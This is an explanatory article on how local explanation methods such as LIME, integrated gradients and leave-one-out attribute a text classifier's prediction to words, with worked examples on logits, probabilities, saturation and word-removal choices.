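# How local explanation methods attribute a text classifier's prediction to words and phrases

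## Text classifiers, local explanations and the worked example

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Most classifiers also output a probability for each class. A local explanation explains why the model gave one particular input its output. For text, it usually looks like a highlighted passage in which each word has an attribution, a number that measures how much the word contributed to the output. Words with positive attributions raise the model's score for the predicted class, and words with negative attributions lower it. Several methods compute attributions, and they often give different results for the same prediction, so users need to know what each method measures and how to check it.

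People want local explanations largely because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) recounts an earlier finding that sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". Such a classifier can still score well on a standard test set, because the ratings are as informative there as in the training reviews. A local explanation that highlighted "7 / 10" would show that the classifier relied on the rating.

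### From text to a probability

BERT, a language model from 2018, has served as the basis for many classifiers. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how it classifies text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise these vectors. In every layer, a mechanism called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted average of information from all the tokens, so the word "score" gets different vectors in a sentence about film music and in a football report.

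BERT also places an extra token, which stands for no word, at the front of every text. This token's final vector represents the whole input. A classifier head, which is a table of weights learned from labelled examples, turns that vector into one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With two classes, one class's logit minus the other's equals the first class's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is that class's probability.

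The model does not record each word's contribution separately at any step. The classification head takes a single vector, in which twelve layers have combined information from every token.

In simpler classifiers, each feature's contribution to a prediction is explicit. Logistic regression gives each feature of the text a weight, and the log-odds are the weighted sum of the features plus a constant. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through a film review that mixes praise ("great", "enjoyable") with complaints ("hokey", "second-rate"). Three positive words at 2.5 each add 7.5, and two negative words at −5 each subtract 10. The other features and the constant bring the total to 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Oddly, the review's length contributes +2.9, without which the classifier would have called the review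 negative.

### Attributions and the two families of methods

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". BERT is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so local methods approximate it near one input with a simpler model. In the additive form that Lundberg and Lee describe, the simpler model is a constant plus a numerical attribution for each feature present. This sum should approximate BERT's output only for the text in question and similar texts, so a word may have a high attribution in one review and none in the next.

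Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from broader ideas that people often confuse with it. They use interpretability to mean a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure. Explanation covers many kinds of justification, including rules and similar examples. Attribution is the narrow task of dividing one prediction into contributions from its features. For text, the features can be tokens, whole words, or spans (runs of neighbouring words treated as one unit).

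*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with ten attribution methods, sorted into two families. Perturbation methods change the input, for example by deleting a word or replacing it with a neutral token, then run the classifier again and record how much its score changes. Gradient methods leave the text unchanged and differentiate the output with respect to each token's embedding, since a word is either present or absent and can't be varied continuously. They compute how fast the output would change if each of the embedding's 768 numbers changed slightly, and most of them then reduce the 768 slopes to one score per token.

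Perturbation and gradient methods are mathematically close, because a gradient describes the effect of a vanishingly small perturbation. But a perturbation method only needs to run the classifier, while a gradient method needs access to the network's internals. According to Poché and colleagues, a perturbation method typically takes 10 to 100 runs of the model and a gradient method takes 5 to 20 gradient computations, a matter of seconds either way. More importantly, deleting a word is a large change that may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, whereas a gradient describes tiny movements around the original text, through points in embedding space that correspond to no word.

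### One token, four methods

Bastings and colleagues show that a word's score can depend on the choice of method. They applied four methods to a BERT sentiment classifier's prediction on one sentence containing the token "eastwood". The sentence came from SST2, a collection of short film-review excerpts with sentiment labels. A gradient method that scores each token by the length of its vector of slopes gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. Gradient × input, which multiplies the slopes by the embedding and adds up the products, gave it the lowest. So did LIME, a perturbation method that fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on partly deleted copies of the text. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from an uninformative input to the real one, put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a sentiment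 could not tell from these scores whether this sentence supports the suspicion.

The rankings may disagree partly because some scores are signed and others are not. The length of a vector is never negative, so a token that pushes hard against the predicted class can rank first by gradient length and last by signed score. Settings may matter too. In the version of the picture in a blog post by Filippova and Ebert (2022), also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, LIME puts "eastwood" mid-range. They don't explain the difference, but they show that LIME's highlights for one input can change noticeably depending on which token replaces deleted words.

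The example sentence is not unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

Two attributions of the same prediction can differ without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey take a model whose output is the product of two features, so it is 1 only when both are present. Integrated gradients measures each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, a reference input meant to carry no information. For an input with both features, each gets ½ if the baseline has neither. If the baseline already contains one of them, that feature gets 0 and the other gets 1. Both results are correct for their baselines, but a user who sees only the highlighted text cannot tell which baseline was used.

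### Faithfulness and plausibility

A user who keeps whichever of the four highlights makes most sense may choose one that misrepresents the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. Their worst case is a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

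An explanation can measurably help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, ignore the silly ones, and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-provided labels, since an explanation has to account for the model's errors as well as its correct predictions.

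*Learning to Explain* (2026), by contrast, prefers plausibility, meaning agreement with human rationales, the words that people mark as their reasons. Its case rests on real defects in the usual tests of faithfulness. Deleting tokens produces inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs). A network may also have redundant pathways, so its prediction can survive the loss of words it did use. And validation tends to be circular without a known right answer. These are good reasons to distrust a faithfulness score, but they don't make plausibility a substitute, because a highlighter trained on human rationales learns which words people would mark, not whether the model used them.

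*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, relative to a set of interventions, such as deletions, and a tolerance. The attributions must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained on interventions of that kind. The paper concludes that neither gradient methods nor perturbation methods meet this standard. Gradient methods fail because sensitivity to a tiny change does not match the effect of a larger one, and perturbation methods fail because their reference inputs are out-of-distribution. This is too harsh as a general verdict, since sensitivity to a tiny change does predict the effect of a larger one if the model is linear, but it correctly identifies the weak point of each family.

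The tolerance also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness. They regard a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn". An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and won't match the model's behavior for some inputs. They prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, which may differ between tasks and even between individual inputs.

A faithful explanation does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which a practitioner's emotion classifier makes errors even though the highlighted words look plausible. The errors occur because different data sources number the emotions differently. As far as the highlights show, the classifier may have used exactly the words it should have.

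### A classifier with a known answer

We can avoid the circularity criticized in *Learning to Explain* if we can inspect how the classifier works. For example, a classifier might compute the log-odds of "positive" for the review "The acting is superb and the score is moving, but the plot is dull" by adding a number for each word. The word "superb" adds 3, "moving" adds 2, "dull" adds −1.5, and every other word adds 0. There is no constant term, so the total is 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.971.

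The review has fourteen words, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to keep some and delete the rest. Eleven of the words have no effect, which leaves eight cases to tell apart:

| Words present, of the three that count | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| superb | 3 | 0.953 |
| moving | 2 | 0.881 |
| dull | −1.5 | 0.182 |
| superb, moving | 5 | 0.993 |
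| superb, dull | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| moving, dull | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| superb, moving, dull | 3.5 | 0.971 |

The true attributions for the log-odds are therefore 3, 2 and −1.5, with 0 for everything else. Deleting "dull" raises the log-odds by 1.5 whichever other words are present, for example from 3.5 to 5 in the full review. The classifier gives "but" a weight of zero, so an explanation that highlighted it would be wrong, even though it would look plausible to a human reader, who takes the word as a sign that the praise is over.

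Earlier work has also tested explanations against transparent models. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) measures the accuracy of LIME, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) and a permutation method on 20 datasets. It uses logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log-odds are an exact sum of terms. Bastings and colleagues instead plant artificial cue words in the training data of an ordinary network, so that the correct explanation is known.

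Real classifiers are rarely this additive. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, cannot represent an additive model over all texts, except in trivial cases. Attention weights sum to one, so attention over a text that repeats a single word averages identical vectors and gives the same result for one copy as for ten. An additive model would add the word's weight ten times. The proof leaves out the signals that encode each token's position, but experiments with unmodified models agree with it. Leemann and colleagues trained transformers on artificial texts labelled by an additive rule, then tested them on repetitions of the word "perfect". The outputs hardly changed with the number of repetitions, whereas plain fully connected networks learned the rule well.

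A local explanation needs additivity only among variants of one text, not over all texts, so the theorem alone does not invalidate it. The same researchers tested that narrower case too. Their alternative gives each token two scores, one for its own effect and one for its weight relative to its neighbours. It predicted the effect of removing up to ten random tokens with as much as 70 per cent less error than the closest competitor. The additive review is therefore an easy test. If a method gets it wrong, the model's complexity is not the reason, but passing does not show that the method will work on BERT.

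Even in this simple example, the effect of "dull" on the probability depends on which other words are present. The word lowers the log-odds by 1.5 wherever it appears, but it lowers the probability by about 0.32 when it stands alone and by only about 0.02 when both words of praise are present.

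## How evidence becomes a probability, and which output to explain

The example classifier adds 3 for "superb", 2 for "moving" and −1.5 for "dull", which gives log-odds of 3.5 for "positive". The sigmoid function, written σ, turns log-odds z into a probability p:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 0.5. As z grows, exp(−z) shrinks and p approaches 1 without reaching it. As z falls further below 0, p approaches 0 in the same way.

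A classifier with n classes has one logit per class, z₁ to zₙ. The softmax function gives class k the probability

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the probabilities sum to one. With two classes, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))), the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. So a two-class prediction depends only on that difference.

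### Why probabilities don't add up

A word's effect on the probability depends on which other words are present, as with "dull", and adding up the effects of separate words can give a probability above 1. From a starting probability of 0.50, "superb" alone raises the probability by 0.45 and "moving" alone raises it by 0.38. Adding both effects to 0.50 gives 1.33, but the actual probability with both words present is 0.993.

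In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1985) used the same kind of example to argue that a difference between probabilities is a bad measure of evidence. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 and going from 3/4 to 1 both add 1/4, but reaching 1 would require absolute proof. Adding 1/4 to 0.9 would give 1.15, which is impossible. In log-odds, going from 1/2 to 3/4 is an increase of about 1.1, while going from 3/4 to 1 is an infinite increase.

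### Weight of evidence and naive Bayes

Good's preferred measure is the weight of evidence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Adding the weight of evidence to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. Alan Turing used the measure in codebreaking in 1941 and named a unit for it, the ban. According to Good, a deciban, or a tenth of a ban, is about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

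Good illustrates the idea with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die (1/3 against 1/6), so each six adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds that the die is loaded. Any other result is 0.8 times as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts 0.22. Ten throws with four sixes therefore add 1.43 to the log-odds. If the odds were even before the throws, the probability that the die is loaded is now 0.81.

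The weights of separate throws add because the throws are independent once we know which die it is. Good states the general theorem that the weights of pieces of evidence add if the pieces are independent given the hypothesis and also independent given its negation.

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, assumes exactly this about words. It treats the words of a review as independent given the class, so that

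log-odds of "positive" = log(P(positive) / P(negative)) + the sum over all words of log(P(word | positive) / P(word | negative))

The example classifier could be a naive Bayes model. The weight of 3 for "superb" would then mean that the word is about 20 times (exp(3)) as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones. "Moving" would be 7.4 times as frequent in positive reviews, and "dull" 4.5 times as frequent in negative ones. All other words would be equally frequent in both. The absence of a constant term would mean that the training data had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

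If only one review in ten were positive, the constant would be log(1/9), or −2.2. The words would still contribute 3.5, but the probability of "positive" would drop from 0.971 to 0.786. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, argue that an explanation should show the base rate separately from the evidence. A probability combines the two, and people tend to neglect base rates.

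They tried this on a naive Bayes classifier of breast tumours, whose weights of evidence they could compute exactly. In one case the model predicted "malignant" because very strong evidence from the cells' concavity and compactness outweighed the base rate, radius and area, which all counted slightly against it. A black-box model outputs the probability of a class given the input, but computing weight of evidence requires the probability of the input given the class, which has to be estimated with another model.

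Words in real text are not independent. Suppose that in the training reviews "tour" and "force" occur only in the phrase "tour de force", and that the phrase is 20 times as frequent in positive reviews. Naive Bayes adds 3 for "tour" and another 3 for "force", which gives odds of about 400 to 1 when the phrase justifies only 20 to 1.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) avoids this double counting by weighing each piece of evidence given the pieces before it. "Tour" then gets 3 and "force" gets 0, because after "tour" the word "force" is certain in either class. The total is now right, but the division depends on the order. If "force" comes first, it gets the 3 and "tour" gets 0. Any method that divides a prediction among overlapping words has to choose how to split the evidence they share, and Shapley values average over all the orders.

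The naive Bayes attributions in this example describe exactly what the model computed, even though the model is overconfident. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 95 per cent of the reviews it gives a 0.95 probability of being positive are positive. The sigmoid and softmax formulas do not guarantee calibration.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) gives the corresponding condition for weight of evidence. A model's log-likelihood ratio counts as weight of evidence only if a score of 3, for example, occurs about 20 times as often when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Without calibration, an attribution of 3 for "superb" describes the classifier's behavior but doesn't measure how strongly the word indicates a positive review.

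### Saturation

Gradient methods need to know how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. Differentiating the sigmoid gives

dp/dz = exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z))²

Since 1 − p equals exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z)), the right-hand side is just p(1 − p). If x is one of the numbers in a word's embedding, the chain rule then gives

dp/dx = p(1 − p) × dz/dx

So the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-odds times p(1 − p). This factor is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.028 at 0.971, the probability for the example review, and to 0.001 at 0.999. If the log-odds are equally sensitive to a word in two reviews, the word's probability gradient is therefore 250 times smaller in a review with a probability of 0.999 than in one with 0.5. This effect, called saturation, can occur even if the model uses the word in the same way in both reviews, because a probability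 near 1 barely changes when the log-odds change slightly.

In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every word in a text, so a single gradient of either output ranks the words the same way, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum looks identical. The factor shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. This saturation causes problems when comparing scores between texts, or when a method such as integrated gradients combines gradients from several points with different probabilities.

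It also distorts the effects of deleting whole words. In the full review, "superb" and "moving" contribute to the log-odds in the ratio 3 to 2, but deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.35 and deleting "moving" lowers it by 0.15, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The distortion is greatest for words that count against a confident prediction, because deleting them pushes the probability closer to 1, where it has little room to rise.

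With more than two classes, each probability depends on every logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the softmax version with the quotient rule. The derivative of pₖ is pₖ(1 − pₖ) with respect to the class's own logit and −pₖpⱼ with respect to the logit of another class j. (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses the same derivative to carry attributions backwards through a softmax layer.) Putting the pieces together gives

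dpₖ/dx = pₖ × (dzₖ/dx − the average of dzⱼ/dx over all classes j, weighted by their probabilities pⱼ)

A word raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit more than it raises the average logit, where each class is weighted by its probability. When the probability pₖ of class k is close to 1, class k makes up almost all of that average, so the difference between the two increases is close to zero. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits.

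Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the pₖ in front but leaves the bracket. For two classes, the gradient of log p is 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds, and at p = 0.971 that factor is only 0.029. The log-probability saturates as p approaches 1 because it can't rise above 0, whereas the log-odds have no upper limit.

### Probability, logit or difference

An explanation of the class "positive" can target at least three numbers: the class's probability, its logit, or the difference between its logit and a rival class's. The library of Poché and colleagues lets the user specify by index which class to explain, even if it isn't the predicted one. But each class has both a logit and a probability, and attributions of the two can differ even in sign.

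Explaining a single logit is a problem because part of the logit may have no effect on the prediction. If we add the same amount t to every logit, each exponential in the softmax formula gains a factor exp(t), and the factors cancel. The example classifier could have logits of 3.5 and 0 for "positive" and "negative", or 1.75 and −1.75, or 103.5 and 100. All three pairs give "positive" a probability of 0.971.

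The amount t can also depend on the text. Suppose a developer changes the classifier so that it adds 10 to both logits whenever the text contains "the". Every prediction stays the same, but an attribution of the "positive" logit now gives "the" a score of 10, more than three times the score of "superb".

Lerma and Lucas (2024), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a real image classifier by taking the activity in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer, multiplying it by 10 and adding the result to every logit. They then ran Grad-CAM, a gradient method that draws a heatmap over the image. When it used logits, the heatmap highlighted the top left corner whether the class being explained was a soccer ball or a maze. When it used probabilities, the heatmap was the same as before the alteration. Further training would not remove the added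 term, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which the term does not change.

The alteration was deliberate, and it is unclear how much ordinary training produces anything like it. Lerma and Lucas think it could conceivably happen by accident. Their argument is only against explaining single logits. A difference between two logits is as safe to explain as a probability, because t cancels when we subtract. In the altered text classifier, "the" adds 10 to both logits, so it contributes 0 to the difference.

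A difference also avoids saturation, but with more than two classes, someone has to choose the rival. It could be the runner-up, or all the other classes together, which gives the log-odds log(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)). Alvarez-Melis and colleagues doubt that anyone would learn much from the evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others. They suggest ruling out groups of classes in stages, for example by explaining first why the disease is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is this particular virus.

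Many methods can easily explain the difference between two classes' logits. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) splits a class's logit into one contribution per word, for an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Subtracting a word's contribution to one class from its contribution to the other gives its contribution to the difference. The same subtraction works for gradients.

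### When a word raises the logit and lowers the probability

Consider a made-up classifier that sorts news stories into sport, business and politics. One story contains the word "sponsor", and the classifier gives these logits with the word and without it:

| Output | With "sponsor" | Without "sponsor" | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of sport | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Logit of business | 1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
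| Logit of politics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of sport | 0.665 | 0.736 | −0.071 |

The word "sponsor" raises the logit of sport, but it raises the logit of business by much more, so deleting it would raise the probability of sport. The word adds 0.5 to the logit lead of sport over politics and takes 1 off its lead over business. An explanation of the sport logit alone would highlight "sponsor" as support for the prediction, and a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that deleting the word would lower the probability of sport.

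Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, prove a theorem about such cases. They call a feature a weak positive contributor to a class if

1 < exp(a) < the weighted average of exp(b) over the other classes

Here a is the feature's contribution to the class's logit, and b is its contribution to another class's logit. The weights are the other classes' probabilities without the feature, rescaled to sum to one. By the theorem, a weak positive contributor always has a negative attribution for the class's probability.

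In the news example, exp(0.5) is 1.65. Without "sponsor", business has 38 per cent of the probability that doesn't go to sport, and politics has 62 per cent. The weighted average is 0.38 × exp(1.5) + 0.62 × exp(0), or 2.31. Since 1.65 lies between 1 and 2.31, the probability of sport falls when the word is present. The word changes the log-odds of sport against the other two classes together by the logarithm of 1.65/2.31, or −0.34.

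The proof compares the softmax formula with and without the feature and cancels the terms they share. It assumes that we can remove a feature perfectly, which is a large assumption for real text. It also defines attribution as the effect of removing the feature from the complete input, so a method that averages over many partial inputs could give a different sign. Cai and colleagues were working on images, where heatmaps sometimes give negative scores to parts of the object that the network has recognised. Their theorem shows that such a score isn't necessarily a mistake, and neither is a negative score on a word clearly related to the predicted topic.

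### Experiments on the choice of target

Lerma and Lucas generally recommend explaining probabilities rather than logits, partly because training optimises probabilities and partly because logits can change without changing the prediction. They make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. Path methods such as integrated gradients are less affected, since they also collect gradients from points where the predicted probability is not yet close to 0 or 1. Lerma and Lucas also tried log-probabilities and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference from ordinary probabilities.

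A recent result on images supports them. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a variant of integrated gradients that introduces an image's coarse structure before its details. They normally explain the probability. When they explained the class's logit instead, the quality score fell in all nine combinations of three datasets and three networks, by an average of 0.129 from about 0.40. The ranking of the methods didn't change.

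They explain this by saying that saturated logits have tiny or unstable gradients. That is strange, because probabilities saturate but logits have no upper limit. The quality score may be part of the reason. It tracks the model's confidence as pixels appear in order of their attribution, and again as they disappear. Attributions of the probability therefore rank pixels by their effect on roughly what the score measures.

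Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, got the opposite result for the same family of methods. They trained image classifiers to switch to a chosen class whenever a hidden trigger pattern was present, so they knew which pixels had caused the prediction. Integrated gradients and related methods found the trigger more accurately when they explained logits rather than probabilities. Grad-CAM and a similar method did better with probabilities, the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas expected. Results for plain gradient methods varied.

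Yang and colleagues also measured how far restoring the highlighted pixels undid the trigger's effect, once in logits and once in probabilities, and each method did better with the same target both times. So a mismatch between the target and the unit of measurement can't be the whole explanation, at least in their tests. Explaining a prediction that a planted trigger decides alone may be a different problem from explaining one for an ordinary photograph, where the evidence is spread over many pixels. I don't think the two results can be reconciled from what is known so far.

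We can't conclude much about text from either result. Kim and colleagues used datasets with 37, 102 and 1,000 classes, so a single logit leaves out at least 36 other classes. A sentiment classifier usually has only two classes, and the difference between their logits fully accounts for both. Kim and colleagues did not test such a difference.

They ran a small trial on text, with 500 examples for each of four combinations of model and sentiment dataset, but didn't compare logits with probabilities. At the setting that worked best for images, their method scored below ordinary integrated gradients in three of the four cases, so success on images need not carry over to text. This is probably because a table of word embeddings doesn't have coarse structure and fine detail as a picture does.

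For a two-class text classifier, the reasons to explain the log-odds are more mathematical than experimental. Explaining them recovers the true weights of the example classifier, and log-odds don't saturate or change when something raises both logits equally. Someone who wants to know how much the probability would change should explain the probability instead, but the attributions will depend heavily on how confident the model already is.

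### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a text without a classifier head. The user puts a review into a prompt, asks whether it is positive or negative, and looks at the probabilities of the next tokens. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a language model as a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary, about 200,000 for GPT-5. To explain an answer, the user picks one token and treats its log-probability as the output. In the post's example, the prompt is "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and the top answer is "No", with a log-probability of −1.018, which is a probability of about 36 per cent.

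For sentiment, the natural output to explain is the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". The two probabilities share a softmax denominator, so this equals the difference between the two logits. The sigmoid of that difference is the probability of "positive" if we allow only these two answers.

Using the log-probability of "positive" alone can mislead, because it also depends on how probable tokens other than the two labels are. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.60 and "negative" 0.02, and the rest goes to other openings, such as "The" or "Overall". Deleting a polite phrase from the prompt might change these figures to 0.30 and 0.01. The log-probability of "positive" falls by 0.69, so the phrase looks like evidence of a good review. But "positive" is 30 times as probable as "negative" both before and after the deletion, so the phrase made the model more likely to begin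 its answer with a label without affecting its choice between the labels.

Some labels are longer than one token. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) handles any output text by keeping the original output fixed and changing the input. For each changed input, it computes the log-probability of every token in the original output, given that input and the output tokens before it, and averages the results. For a one-token label, this average is the label's log-probability.

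All of this requires access to the model's probabilities. Mindful Modeler notes that GPT-5 and Claude did not provide them, and that GPT-4 and Gemini gave only those of the top few tokens. Without them, a user can still record whether the answer changes when words are removed, but a word whose removal lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.60 seems to have no effect, because the answer is still "positive". *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* instead measures how similar the new output text is to the original. This gives a graded score for long answers but helps little when the answer is a single label.

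## Removing words and choosing what replaces them

The simplest perturbation method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, removes one word at a time. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) credits Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko with proposing it in 2008 as a way to explain single predictions. The name occlusion comes from Zeiler and Fergus's work on images. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied the idea to neural networks that process text.

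### Leave-one-out

For a text x, the attribution of word i is

attribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f is the output to explain, such as a probability or the log-odds. The procedure runs the classifier once on the full text and once more for each word, so the fourteen-word example review needs 15 runs and a 400-word review needs 401.

| Word deleted | Log-odds left | Probability left | Attribution, in probability | Attribution, in log-odds |
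|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.348 | 3 |
| moving | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.153 | 2 |
| dull | 5 | 0.993 | −0.023 | −1.5 |
| any other | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out recovers the true weights of any additive classifier when the change in its output is measured in log-odds, because every other word's term cancels in the subtraction. If the change is measured in probability, saturation makes "dull" seem one-fifteenth as important as "superb", although its weight is half as large.

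Li and colleagues used a third measure, the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. In a film-review excerpt labelled negative, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90. Deleting it therefore cut the model's loss (minus the log-probability of the correct label) by 90 per cent, which is equivalent to raising that label's probability from, for example, 0.10 to 0.79.

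However, relative changes in loss are hard to compare between models. At a probability of 0.99 the loss is 0.01, so a deletion that lowers the probability to 0.35 scores about 104, whereas no deletion can score below −1. The most accurate of Li and colleagues' three networks gave "masterpiece" an average score of 104, and the least accurate gave it 3.3. They infer that the better network focuses more on sentiment words, but part of the gap could reflect that network's greater confidence.

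### Redundant evidence

Suppose the classifier also has weights for phrases, and a second review reads "An absolute triumph and a pure joy, but the plot is dull." The phrases "absolute triumph" and "pure joy" add 6 each and "dull" subtracts 1.5, so the log-odds are 10.5 and the probability of "positive" is 0.99997.

Deleting either phrase alone leaves log-odds of 4.5 and lowers the probability by only 0.011. Deleting both leaves log-odds of −1.5, lowers the probability by 0.818 and changes the prediction to "negative". Someone who saw only the two scores of 0.011 would probably conclude that neither phrase mattered, although the prediction depends entirely on them.

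*AISA* (2026) applies leave-one-out to written accounts of incidents in highway construction and interprets words with scores near zero as ones that "the prediction did not depend on". But the scores measure changes in probability, so two strong phrases could both score near zero if either one is enough to keep the probability high when the other is removed.

Explaining the log-odds solves the problem here by giving each phrase its true score of 6, but only because the classifier is additive. If the classifier counted strong praise once, however many phrases expressed it, the log-odds would be 4.5 with one phrase or both. Deleting either phrase alone would then change nothing, so each would score zero on any scale.

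Li and colleagues found similar redundancy in word embeddings. One of 50 dimensions dominated almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained the network, another became dominant, and removing both did not hurt performance after retraining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that masking one word may make another more important. To detect this, a method has to remove several words together, as LIME and Shapley values do.

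### What stands in the gap

The formula doesn't define "x without word i." Sarpong and Commey list the meaning of a feature's absence among the choices a study should report because they can change an attribution. For text, this choice is a removal function, the rule for what replaces a missing word.

The simplest method is to delete the word without replacing it, which shortens the text and moves every later word forward. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) warn in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that changing the number or position of tokens can affect an explanation directly, as well as through the prediction.

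Deleting words also produces bad grammar. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, give the example "It's a masterpiece", which becomes "It's a" when "masterpiece" is deleted. They imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Almost any deletion from a positive review would then lower the probability of "positive", so even words without sentiment would look important. In a negative review, the same deletions would seem to have no effect.

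Replacing a word instead of deleting it keeps the text the same length. One option is the unknown token, which stands for words outside the model's vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer splits rare words into known pieces, so this token rarely appears when a BERT classifier is trained. Another option is the mask token, which marks the hidden words that BERT learns to predict before it is trained as a classifier. A third option is to replace the word's embedding with a vector of zeros, which is not the embedding of any word.

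An attention mask leaves the word's embedding unchanged but stops the other tokens from drawing information from it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses this method for models that take both images and text. It argues that an attention mask excludes the token, whereas the alternatives replace the old signal with a new one, since even black pixels carry information.

### Averaging over likely substitutes

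Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, instead replace the word with every token that could plausibly stand there and average the results:

p(class | text without word i) = the sum over all tokens w of P(w | the other words) × p(class | text with w in place of word i)

BERT estimates how likely each replacement word is in the surrounding text, and the classifier computes the label's probability with that replacement. The method averages the classifier's probabilities, weighting each by BERT's estimate. The word's attribution is the label's log-odds for the original text minus the log-odds for this average.

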